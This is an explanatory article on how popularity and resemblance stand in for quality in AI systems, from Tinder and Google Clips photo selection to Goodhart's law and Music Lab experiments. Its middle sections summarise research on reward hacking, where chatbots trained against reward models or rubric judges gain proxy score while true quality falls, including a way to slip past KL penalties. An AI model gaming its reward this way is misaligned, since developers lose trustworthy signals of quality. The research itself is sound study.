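# Popularity and resemblance as stand-ins for quality in AI systems, and how they go wrong

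## How a measurable stand-in for quality enters an AI system

Many AI systems are meant to find or produce something good, such as a flattering photograph, an article worth reading, a song the listener will enjoy or a helpful answer. Developers have no way to measure this kind of quality, so they have the system optimize for something they can measure. This is usually popularity (how many people have chosen, bought or liked an item) or resemblance (how close an item comes to examples that somebody has already approved). Search engines, social media feeds, image generators, chatbots and the programs that select text for training language models all depend on one or both. These stand-ins work well enough that users rarely notice them, but they fail in similar ways across products.

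### Picking the best photo

The dating app Tinder offers a simple example. Users swipe right on profiles they like, and the app's Photo Selector feature searches the pictures on a user's phone and suggests which ones to post. Yoon (2025) explains the steps in *How On-Device AI Models Find Your Best Tinder Profile Photos*. The app takes a reference picture of the user's face from a selfie or an existing profile photo. It then discards pictures without a face and compares the remaining faces with the reference. For each picture that passes, a model built by Tinder estimates the probability that it will receive likes, and this estimate is the picture's score. The app sorts the pictures by score and runs a safety check on the top 100 before it recommends any.

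The model predicts which photos will get likes, not which are best. A friend helping to choose might look for the most flattering picture, the most honest one, or the one most likely to attract somebody compatible. Yoon hopes for profiles that feel genuine and show personality. But a learning program improves by comparing its guesses with known answers, thousands or millions of times, and nobody has a large collection of photos labeled by how much personality they show. Tinder does have a record of who swiped right on whom. Yoon does not describe the data used to train the model, though swipes are the obvious source.

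The target quality is what a system's makers or users want more of, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity they use in its place, here the probability of a like. A label is the score or category attached to a training example, such as whether a particular viewer liked a photo, and the system learns to predict it. Selection pressure is how strongly the system favours items that score high on the proxy. If a phone held 1,000 usable pictures of its owner, keeping the top 100 would be fairly mild selection, and keeping only the top one would be severe. This matters because a proxy that is right about most photos can still be wrong about the few that score highest.

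### Four points of entry

Developers can introduce a proxy for quality when they choose the training data, label it, set the model's training objective, or rank or evaluate its outputs. Google Clips, a hands-free camera that automatically recorded short videos, involved such choices at all four stages, and *Automatic Photography with Google Clips* (Agarwala, 2018) describes them in unusual detail.

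The training data came from thousands of videos in situations where the team imagined people using the camera. The team had already decided that it wanted candid moments of people and pets doing interesting things, and it made no attempt to teach the camera about composition, colour balance or light. Tinder's *What’s Photo Selector?*, by contrast, lists lighting and composition among the elements of a good profile photo. The two companies therefore had different working definitions of a good picture, and neither came from the data.

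Developers often choose a language model's training data with a quality filter, a program that scores documents and keeps only those above a threshold. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) note that developers often use Wikipedia, books and news as the standard for choosing web text. They ran the filter used for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, on articles from American high school newspapers. The filter was more likely to rate a newspaper as high quality if it came from a larger school in a wealthier, better educated, urban area, and its ratings did not correspond to factuality or literary acclaim. A proxy used at this stage is hard to undo later, because the model is never trained on the text that the filter removed.

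For Clips, Google hired expert photographers and video editors to pick the best short segments from the footage, intending the algorithm to emulate their choices. These picks were not enough to learn from on their own, because they only marked some segments as good, and the model needed a smooth scale from perfect to terrible. The team therefore cut each video into short segments, showed human raters random pairs, and asked which they preferred. Raters were very consistent when they compared pairs, but less so when they had to give a number. The team used more than 50 million comparisons, on clips from over 1,000 videos, to produce a continuous quality score along the length of each video.

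This is careful work, but the camera's owner wants the moments that matter to the owner's family, and the label records only which of two clips a rater preferred. The rater presumably didn't know anyone in the clips.

Practical pressures push labels further from the target. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Chancellor, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about how they turn a fuzzy concept into a variable that a model can predict. They tried to satisfy five criteria: validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements. Only validity, which social scientists call construct validity, concerns how well the variable captures the intended concept. The other four concern convenience. When a candidate variable failed on one of them, for example because models could not predict it well, the data scientists might swap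 it for another. This is sensible engineering, but it means they can choose a label because it is easy to predict.

A model can reproduce its labels almost perfectly while the labels measure the wrong thing, so a good test score is little evidence that the label was the right one. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) groups the sources of statistical bias in labels under the term "target variable bias", and its framework treats measurement and prediction as separate problems.

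The training objective is the rule that tells the model which outputs count as better during learning. In Clips the model gave every frame a score and averaged the frame scores across a segment. If raters preferred segment A to segment B, training adjusted the model so that

score(A) > score(B)

for as many pairs as possible. The frame score depended only on what an image recogniser found in the frame. Google's recognition technology knew over 27,000 labels for objects, concepts and actions; the photographers chose a few hundred that seemed relevant to interest, and the team added those that correlated most with the raters' scores. A moment that mattered for some reason outside this list, such as a last visit to a grandparent's house, could earn nothing for that reason. Chatbot developers use a similar construction when they train a reward model, which learns from human comparisons of answers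 and whose scores then train the chatbot.

Ranking and evaluation come last. The Clips team added hand-set bonuses to the learned score for faces (especially familiar ones), smiles and pets, and later for hugs, kisses, jumping and dancing. Even after 50 million comparisons, the learned score did not favour these things as much as the developers wanted. The camera saved a clip when a frame's quality passed a threshold that depended on how much it had recently shot. It later reviewed the saved clips and transferred only the best and least repetitive ones to the phone.

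Newer products can create a picture as well as choose one. In *5 features for taking perfect group photos with Pixel 10*, Thompson (2025) reports that Google's phone analyses up to 150 frames of a group to find one where everybody looks right, and makes a composite if no frame will do. The phone's working definition of "right" then helps determine what the composite looks like.

Evaluation can hide a bad proxy instead of revealing it. Yoon says Tinder wanted to judge Photo Selector by its effects on match rates and photo uploads. A match requires a like from each side, so the match rate is closely related to what the model already predicts. If the selector consistently favoured pictures that attract likes but misrepresent the person, match rates could rise and the evaluation would count that as success.

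### From counting likes to recognising likeable things

Smart Photos, an earlier Tinder feature, relied much more directly on popularity. Fortune (2016) reported its launch that October. According to Tinder's *Introducing Smart Photos for the Most Swipeworthy You*, the app alternates which of a user's photos other people see first, records how they swipe, and moves the most successful photo to the front. The company reported up to 12% more matches in testing. The feature uses a popularity signal, a count of how many people chose, bought, liked or linked to an item. Engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies and viewing time, is a similar signal. Both are based on what people do, which can differ from their stated preferences, meaning what they say they want when asked.

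Measuring resemblance requires a reference set rather than a large group of people. The set is a collection of approved examples that the system treats as the standard of quality, such as the Clips curators' selections or the Wikipedia articles and books used to build a text filter. Whoever assembles the set decides what counts as good, and the system applies that judgement to everything else.

A popularity count cannot rate a photo that nobody has seen, so Smart Photos has to show each picture to strangers before scoring it. Photo Selector cannot do that with the thousands of private pictures on a phone, so it scores them by their resemblance to popular photos.

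In rough outline, developers collect photos, each with a record of whether the viewer liked it, and train a model to estimate the probability of a like from the pixels alone. The model improves by finding visual features that liked photos share and other photos lack, perhaps soft light, a centred face, or a beach. A new photo has no likes to count, so the model scores it on those features. A high score now means that the photo looks like photos people liked, which have become a reference set even though no curator chose them.

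A predicted count of likes carries less information about a photo than an actual count, because it is based on how similar photos did and can miss whatever is odd or charming about this one. It is weakest for a photo unlike any in the training data. Smart Photos compares several pictures of the same person, so only the picture varies. A model trained on many people's photos may partly learn which faces attract likes, unless its developers control for this. The wording also changes with the method. Yoon writes of the probability of receiving likes, while Tinder's help page refers to elements that "make for good profile photos".

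The families overlap somewhat. Smart Photos does some prediction, because it also considers each viewer's swiping habits when choosing which picture to show. Clips started with a reference set that experts chose but came to rely mainly on the recorded choices of many raters. It then applied what it had learned to scenes that no rater had seen.

### Why developers use proxies anyway

Developers use measurable stand-ins for quality mainly because they cost less than expert judgement. Users generate likes, purchases and links in the ordinary course of using a product, and a program can score a billion items as easily as a thousand. Experts cannot assess items at that scale. Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017), in *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, call popularity and engagement "intuitive and scalable proxies for quality", and they add the usual justification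 that good items attract early attention, become more visible, and so rise to the top.

They tested this reasoning in a simulation. Each item has a fixed quality between 0 and 1, defined as the chance that a user picks it without knowing its popularity. At each step, the simulation selects one item. With probability β, it selects by popularity, choosing the item ranked r with probability proportional to r^(−α). Otherwise, it selects in proportion to quality. The smaller α is, the further users explore beyond the top few items in the ranking. The researchers ran a million selections for each simulated market and repeated each setting 1,000 times.

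With no influence from popularity, the average quality of the selected items was about 2/3. With popularity alone, it fell to 1/2, the same as random picking. Average quality was highest with a moderate influence from popularity, at α = 1 and β of roughly 0.4. Popularity only lowered quality when users explored widely, but if they looked at little beyond the top items, early luck permanently fixed the ranking through a feedback loop, in which a system's choices shape the data it uses to make its next choices.

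This supports using proxies, but only when some people still judge quality for themselves. At the best setting, six selections in ten were still based on quality. Popularity helped by amplifying other people's independent judgements, and without them it had nothing useful to amplify. Every item in the simulation also had an assigned true quality, so the ranking could be checked against it. Real platforms have no such check, and people disagree about what the true quality is.

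### Goodhart's law

The best-known warning about proxies comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart commented on this at a conference in Sydney that year, and a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography identifies his paper on British monetary management as the first reference to Goodhart's law. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) repeats the wording that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The first-person account in *Goodhart’s law* (2018) calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and adds that the breakdown seemed most extreme in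 the measures that banks had chosen as targets. The most familiar version comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on audit in British universities, where the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version is easier to remember but omits Goodhart's qualification "tend to". In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, the problem arises because people learn how a program scores them and alter their data to suit. A proxy can also go wrong on data that doesn't respond to scoring, such as the pictures on a phone. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways in which pushing a metric too far becomes useless or harmful.

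## Why a proxy that tracks quality fails when it is maximised

Developers usually justify a proxy by showing that it correlates with quality across a sample of ordinary items. That is a sensible check for a system that will sort ordinary items, but it is much weaker evidence that the highest-scoring item is good. Extreme items are rare in any sample, so a proxy can be badly wrong about them with little effect on the correlation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) state formally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a positive correlation between proxy and target in a reference sample does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target. They conclude that developers need to validate a proxy under the selection pressure it will face in use.

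A proxy can also be inaccurate without doing harm. If every photo's score were ten points too high, the ranking would still be right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a constant error like this to show that miscalibration alone can't make selection counterproductive. Problems arise when the error varies between items, because selection then favours the items whose scores are most inflated.

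### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures, which often occur together.

Regressional failure happens because an imperfect proxy contains some error, so selecting for high scores selects for errors that raise the score as well as for real quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate will probably play less well than their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also fairly mild, since in their simple model taller players are still better on average. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure hardly belongs under Goodhart's law, because the name suggests something going unexpectedly wrong and this is only the error that any imperfect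 correlation implies.

Extremal failure happens when selection reaches a range where the proxy's usual relationship with quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for, so its readings are a good guide to damage in ordinary weather but not in a hurricane. A straight line fitted to a relationship that only looks straight over the observed range fails in the same way outside that range.

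Regressional and extremal failures can happen when a system only chooses among existing items, but causal failure happens when somebody changes the items. Students with high marks have usually learned more, but changing a student's marks doesn't teach the student anything. This matters for systems that create pictures as well as choosing them. Suppose holiday photos get more likes because people look relaxed on holiday. Choosing a real beach photo then tends to find a relaxed face, but adding a beach to an office portrait doesn't make the person in it look relaxed.

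In an adversarial failure, other people respond to the measure for their own purposes. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect the reward, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

### What selection does to an honest but noisy score

A small calculation shows how much quality a regressional failure costs. Suppose each item has a quality Q, and the proxy adds an independent error E:

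P = Q + E

Q and E each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between P and Q is then about 0.71, which most fields would consider strong.

A system scores 1,000 items and keeps the one with the highest P. The largest of 1,000 standard normal values averages about 3.2. P has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest P averages about 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in P, so on average each makes up half of any given score. The selected item's expected quality is therefore only about 2.3, compared with 3.2 if the system could rank by Q directly.

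| Items to choose from | Winner's proxy score | Winner's expected quality | Expected quality if Q could be used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the share of a high score reflecting real quality is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)), which is one half here.

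Selection still helps a lot in this example. A random item has an expected quality of 0, and the winner gets better as the pool grows. But the gap between the winner's score and its true quality also grows, from 1.1 points with ten items to 3.4 with a million. A developer who takes the winning score at face value will therefore overestimate the winner's quality more with larger pools.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional failure is the easiest kind to correct for, because Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment. Here that means halving every score, which fixes the developer's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same item wins. The adjustment can change the winner only when some scores are noisier than others. For example, a photo with a 90% like rate from ten viewers should lose more of its apparent lead than one with the same rate from ten thousand.

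### What selection does to a small bias

Besides random error, which favours nobody in particular, many proxies contain systematic error that favours some people over others. For example, a photo scorer may give higher scores to a certain kind of face, or a text filter may select more writing from a certain kind of school.

Suppose two groups of equal size have the same distribution of quality, again standard normal. The proxy measures quality perfectly except that it adds 0.5 to the scores of one group. At a threshold of 1, about 31% of the favoured group and 16% of the other group pass, a ratio of about 1.9. At a threshold of 3, 0.62% and 0.13% pass, a ratio of about 4.6. The favoured group then makes up 82% of those selected, although its members are no better than the rest.

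The bonus stays the same size, but its effect grows as the threshold rises. A bell curve falls by a larger and larger proportion towards its edge, so shifting it by a fixed amount makes a larger proportional difference further out. The bonus also lowers the quality of those selected. At a threshold of 1, about a third of them would have failed without the bonus, and at 3 nearly two thirds would have.

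An auditor who compares the average scores of two groups will find a difference of half a standard deviation, which may look tolerable. But a feed that shows only the highest-scoring posts could still consist overwhelmingly of posts from one group, so audits need to measure bias among the items the system selects.

### Leaving things out

In both calculations, the proxy was meant to measure everything that mattered. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that omits some of it. A human wants more of each of L attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a robot, which then steadily improves the ones it has been told about. Every attribute uses some of a limited resource, so getting more of one eventually means accepting less of another.

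Their example is a content feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four amounts. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the amounts can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, while revenue is easy, so the proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

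Suppose the feed starts out strong on diversity and well-being, and no attribute can fall below zero. These starting values are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy maximised | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

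Early optimisation helps because the feed was neglecting revenue and engagement. But optimisation then continues past the best point and leaves the designer worse off than at the start. The proxy rises throughout, so the designer can't tell from their own figures when optimisation starts to do harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its minimum. If one of them were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so that state could not have been the highest-scoring one available.

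The losses in the table are limited because the attributes cannot fall below zero. The second theorem gives the conditions under which losses have no limit. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push the human's utility below any given level, however bad. This holds for every method of optimisation and every proxy that omits at least one attribute. The main condition is that pushing the world too far in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable, and diminishing returns to each attribute are roughly enough to guarantee this.

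The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that everything competes for the same resource. If community well-being brought in advertising revenue, a robot maximising revenue would have a reason to protect it. Many real attributes presumably support each other up to a point and then compete. The theorem also concerns the limit of optimisation, so it doesn't show how soon the harm arrives.

A proxy that rewards the right goal can still go badly wrong if it also gives a little credit for something that is only a means to that goal. The 2025 paper *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes an example in which the proxy gives the final goal a reward of M and mistakenly gives an intermediate step M/20. Reaching the final goal commits the system to a long unproductive period, so it gets the best average score by staying at the intermediate step permanently.

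Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, extend the worry to very capable agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes. They call performance catastrophic when it falls well below what a completely uninformed policy would achieve. They prove, under their conditions, that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since simple or random behaviour is safe in their model. A robot with a random, untrained controller falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

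### Errors with heavy tails

The noisy score in the first calculation stayed useful however large the pool, because its error followed a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what can happen when very large errors are more common. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as it does for stock market returns. Extreme values are much rarer in light-tailed distributions, such as the normal.

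If quality and error are both normally distributed, an item with a total score of 10 most likely got 5 from each. Normal values become rarer as their squares grow, and 5² + 5² is 50, while 10² + 0² is 100. A very high score is therefore evidence of high quality as well as good luck. If the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score is more likely to come from one enormous error than from two fairly large contributions, so it is almost no evidence of quality.

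Kwa and colleagues prove two results for the case where quality and error are independent. If the error meets a condition slightly stronger than being light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected items rises without bound as the selection threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, their expected quality instead falls back to the average across all items.

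Chatbot developers have a standard precaution against bad reward scores, which is to penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence. For a new distribution of outputs P and an original one Q, this is the sum over outputs x of

P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x))

Heavy tails can defeat this precaution too. A chatbot could behave normally except that, with probability c/t, it produces an answer whose score exceeds some huge value t. Its average reward would rise by about c or more, and its KL divergence from the original model would be roughly (c/t) · log(1/F(t)), where F(t) is the original chance of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed score the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases while the gain in reward remains. The model can therefore look almost identical to the original and get an arbitrarily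 high reward without becoming any more useful. The proof shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would often fail to reach one.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) also find that the tail of the error distribution determines the outcome. They distinguish a weak version of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong version, where it is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) summarises their results as showing that optimisation remains beneficial when the goal has a heavier tail than the error.

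Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models on 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and 16,000 chatbot responses. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one of the tests on random text was ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring gibberish also found no extreme scores. If quality and error were also independent, optimising harder for these models' scores should have kept producing better answers.

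### Measurements on language models

Gao and colleagues wanted to know what happens to the real quality of a chatbot's answers as it optimises them for a reward model's score. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for human judgement and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

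They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training gradually changes the chatbot so that it produces higher-scoring answers. Either way, the gold reward first rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold reward:

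best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly it decays. In the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more comparisons both helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Making the chatbot larger did not make the proxy fail noticeably sooner. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early.

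Regressional failure can't explain the fall, because under the simple noise model average quality always rises with proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, longer answers might be reliably better in the training data, so the proxy learns to reward length and continues to reward it after extra length has stopped helping.

Kwa and colleagues suggest that their light-tailed results and Gao's falling curves are compatible because quality and error are not independent. Their counterexample shows that a slight dependence can be enough to make selection fail. Quality is standard normal. Items with quality between −1 and 1 get a score with a random error of standard deviation 2, and all other items get an accurate score. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the expected quality of items scoring above a threshold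 falls to zero as the threshold rises, because a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre item with a large error than from an excellent item. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not.

Later researchers have found similar curves with quite different proxies. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Gao's reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. A more accurate proxy does not necessarily prevent the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before giving a score. They outperform simpler ones in validation tests, but the advantage shrinks and often reverses once a chatbot trains against them.

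Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and use the grades as the training reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and had a stronger judge grade its answers every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge is also a language model and could be wrong, but a constant bias would not make its score fall while the training judge's score rose.

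Maximising some proxies never visibly improves quality, even at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. After training, its answers were on average 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. On a separate set of 320 questions, it got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong.

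The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured is common but not universal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that, in theoretical work on best-of-n and similar methods, quality can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then improve, depending on how the proxy's errors relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

### When a proxy stays useful

A proxy is safest under mild selection, and recent work gives some idea of what counts as mild. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

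√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and may start to do damage. The logarithm makes extra data a slow remedy. Taken literally, doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would require about a trillion. The formula has the same origin as the table of noisy scores above, where going from a thousand items to a million raised the winner's quality by only half.

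Developers also need a measure of quality that the system is not optimising, so that they can see when to stop training. The stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment cost 20 times as much as the training judge, which is too expensive for every answer but affordable for occasional checks. Those checks would have shown that training should stop near step 240. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) recommends using several metrics together with qualitative accounts. This should help most when the metrics have different weaknesses, since metrics that all reward length will all overrate long answers.

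Changing the proxy during optimisation makes its errors harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues randomly dropped 30 to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single shortcut worked every time. Late in training, this raised the stronger judge's score for the largest model by up to 2 points on medicine and 7 on science. Quality still declined after its peak, though by less. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons has a similar benefit, and Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gain proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that retraining reduced over-optimisation, but the improvements levelled off after about three rounds.

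Capping the reward removes the incentive to chase one enormous error, and Kwa and colleagues note that this prevents the catastrophic case they describe. But a cap isn't always appropriate. With capped rewards, a trading program would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two remedies work in their model when a proxy omits attributes people value. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this is hard when nobody has a list of them. The other is for people to keep revising the proxy to cover whatever currently matters most. Revision guarantees improvement only if the system does not waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

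## Popularity counts and the feedback loops they create

When an app ranks songs by downloads, the ranking affects the downloads. More people notice the song at the top, some download it, and those downloads help keep it there. A song further down may be just as good, but fewer people will try it. A popularity count can therefore start out fairly accurate and become less so because people rely on it, whereas the proxies in the previous section had errors before anyone used them to select anything.

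A probability model called a Pólya urn shows how much popularity can depend on luck. Two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks one with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. The shares eventually settle, but every split is equally likely, and in half of all runs the leading song ends up with more than three quarters of the downloads. Anyone who saw only one run might reasonably conclude that the leader was the better song.

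### The Music Lab experiment

Real markets only run once, so nobody can check whether a hit would have been a hit a second time. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this problem by running several copies of the same market. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a website popular with teenagers. The researchers drew the bands at random from a music-hosting site and left out any that toured widely or had many page views. Two pop music experts recognised none of the bands or songs. Participants could play a song, rate it from one to five stars, and download it.

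The site randomly assigned each participant to either an independent group or one of eight "worlds". People in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs. People in a world also saw how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All counts started at zero, and nobody could see the counts in another world.

The researchers ran this design twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group each time. In the first experiment, each participant saw the songs in a random order. In the second, participants in the worlds saw the songs listed from most to least downloaded, while the independent group still saw them in random order.

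| | Random order | Sorted by popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of playing the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance of playing a mid-ranked song | about 7% | about 5% |
| Inequality of downloads in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

These figures come from *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009), which measures inequality with the Gini coefficient. The coefficient is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if a single song has them all. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, which had a Gini coefficient of 0.19 in the second experiment.

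Success also became harder to predict. Each song's share of downloads differed more between pairs of worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Sorting songs by popularity increased this difference by about 50%, although the increase narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. According to Salganik and colleagues, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

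The researchers defined a song's quality as its share of downloads in the independent group, so "best" here means most popular without social influence. The experiment can therefore show that visible counts distort what people would have chosen separately, but not that they distort musical merit. In the later paper, Salganik and Watts call this measure "appeal" and note that it isn't necessarily the same as quality.

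Appeal also depends on who is choosing. For a third experiment, Salganik and Watts recruited 2,930 people who were older and more international than the earlier participants. The two groups' independent choices correlated only weakly (r = 0.37). The ballad "Life's Mystery" finished in the bottom half in six of the second experiment's eight worlds, but it came fifth and sixth in the third experiment's two worlds.

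Inequality was about as high as before, but outcomes seemed to vary less between worlds. The new participants in these worlds played 7.2 songs each on average, compared with 3.5 in the second experiment. Salganik and Watts suspect that this wider listening kept appealing songs from going unnoticed.

### When the ranking is false

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts also tested whether false popularity could become real. The experiment had 12,207 participants. The researchers let people download songs for a while, then inverted the ranking in two worlds. The most popular song swapped list positions and download counts with the least popular, the second with the 47th, and so on down to the middle. New downloads then added to these false counts.

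For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The main exceptions were the best songs, which eventually recovered, so the market as a whole never settled into the inverted order. Popularity still became a poorer guide to appeal, and participants downloaded fewer songs overall. A platform that ranks items badly may therefore lose business as well as mislead its users.

The recovery of the best songs raises the possibility that popularity corrects itself if people are given enough time. This is the argument of van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*. Suppose people choose between two options, and one is worse in the sense that fewer people would pick it independently. The worse option can keep an accidental lead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did:

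chance that the next person picks it ≥ its share of past choices

For example, suppose 15% of people would pick the worse option on their own, but by chance 95% of the first group did. If later people weigh their own taste and the crowd's choice equally, about 55% of the second group will pick it, halfway between 15% and 95%. If the two groups are the same size, the worse option's overall share is now 75%, so about 45% of the third group will pick it. Its lead keeps shrinking until the better option overtakes it. In the Pólya urn, people have no taste of their own and follow the existing shares, so an early lead has no tendency to shrink.

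Van de Rijt reanalysed the Music Lab data by splitting each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the independent group's ranking more closely than the earlier ones did. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78 when songs appeared in random order, and from 0.57 to 0.66 when the site sorted them by popularity. Similar-sized samples of independent listeners would have given about 0.79 and 0.75. The correction was therefore almost complete when the order was random but clearly unfinished when songs were sorted by popularity, which looks more like a real chart or feed.

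Salganik and colleagues concluded that more participants would probably not have changed their results much, because their measures of inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. The two findings can be reconciled because those measures use all downloads since the start, so early luck stays in the totals even after new listeners begin to choose differently.

The inverted worlds also support van de Rijt's view. Among the later half of participants after the inversion, the song that had been most popular got more downloads than the song that had taken its place in both worlds (75 to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other). He then ran a longer experiment with seven choices between two pictures, pieces of music or texts, and the better option eventually led in every trial.

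However, all these participants could easily find the unpopular option. Van de Rijt limits his argument to such cases and excludes those where media attention or shelf space restricts access. A feed with millions of posts restricts access severely, since people can't come to like a post they never see. His results are therefore better evidence about showing a count beside every item than about using the count to decide which items people see.

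### How much popularity a ranking can use

The strongest reply to blanket criticism of popularity is that a moderate amount of it can help people find better items, as Nematzadeh and colleagues found in the simulation described earlier. Written out for item i, with popularity rank rᵢ and quality qᵢ, its two selection formulas are:

popularity choice: P(i) = rᵢ^(−α) / Σⱼ rⱼ^(−α)

quality choice: P(i) = qᵢ / Σⱼ qⱼ

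The exponent α is the exploration cost. With 100 items and no ties, it has this effect:

| Exploration cost α | Popularity choices going to the top item | Going to the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 27% |
| 1 | 19% | 56% |
| 2 | 61% | 95% |

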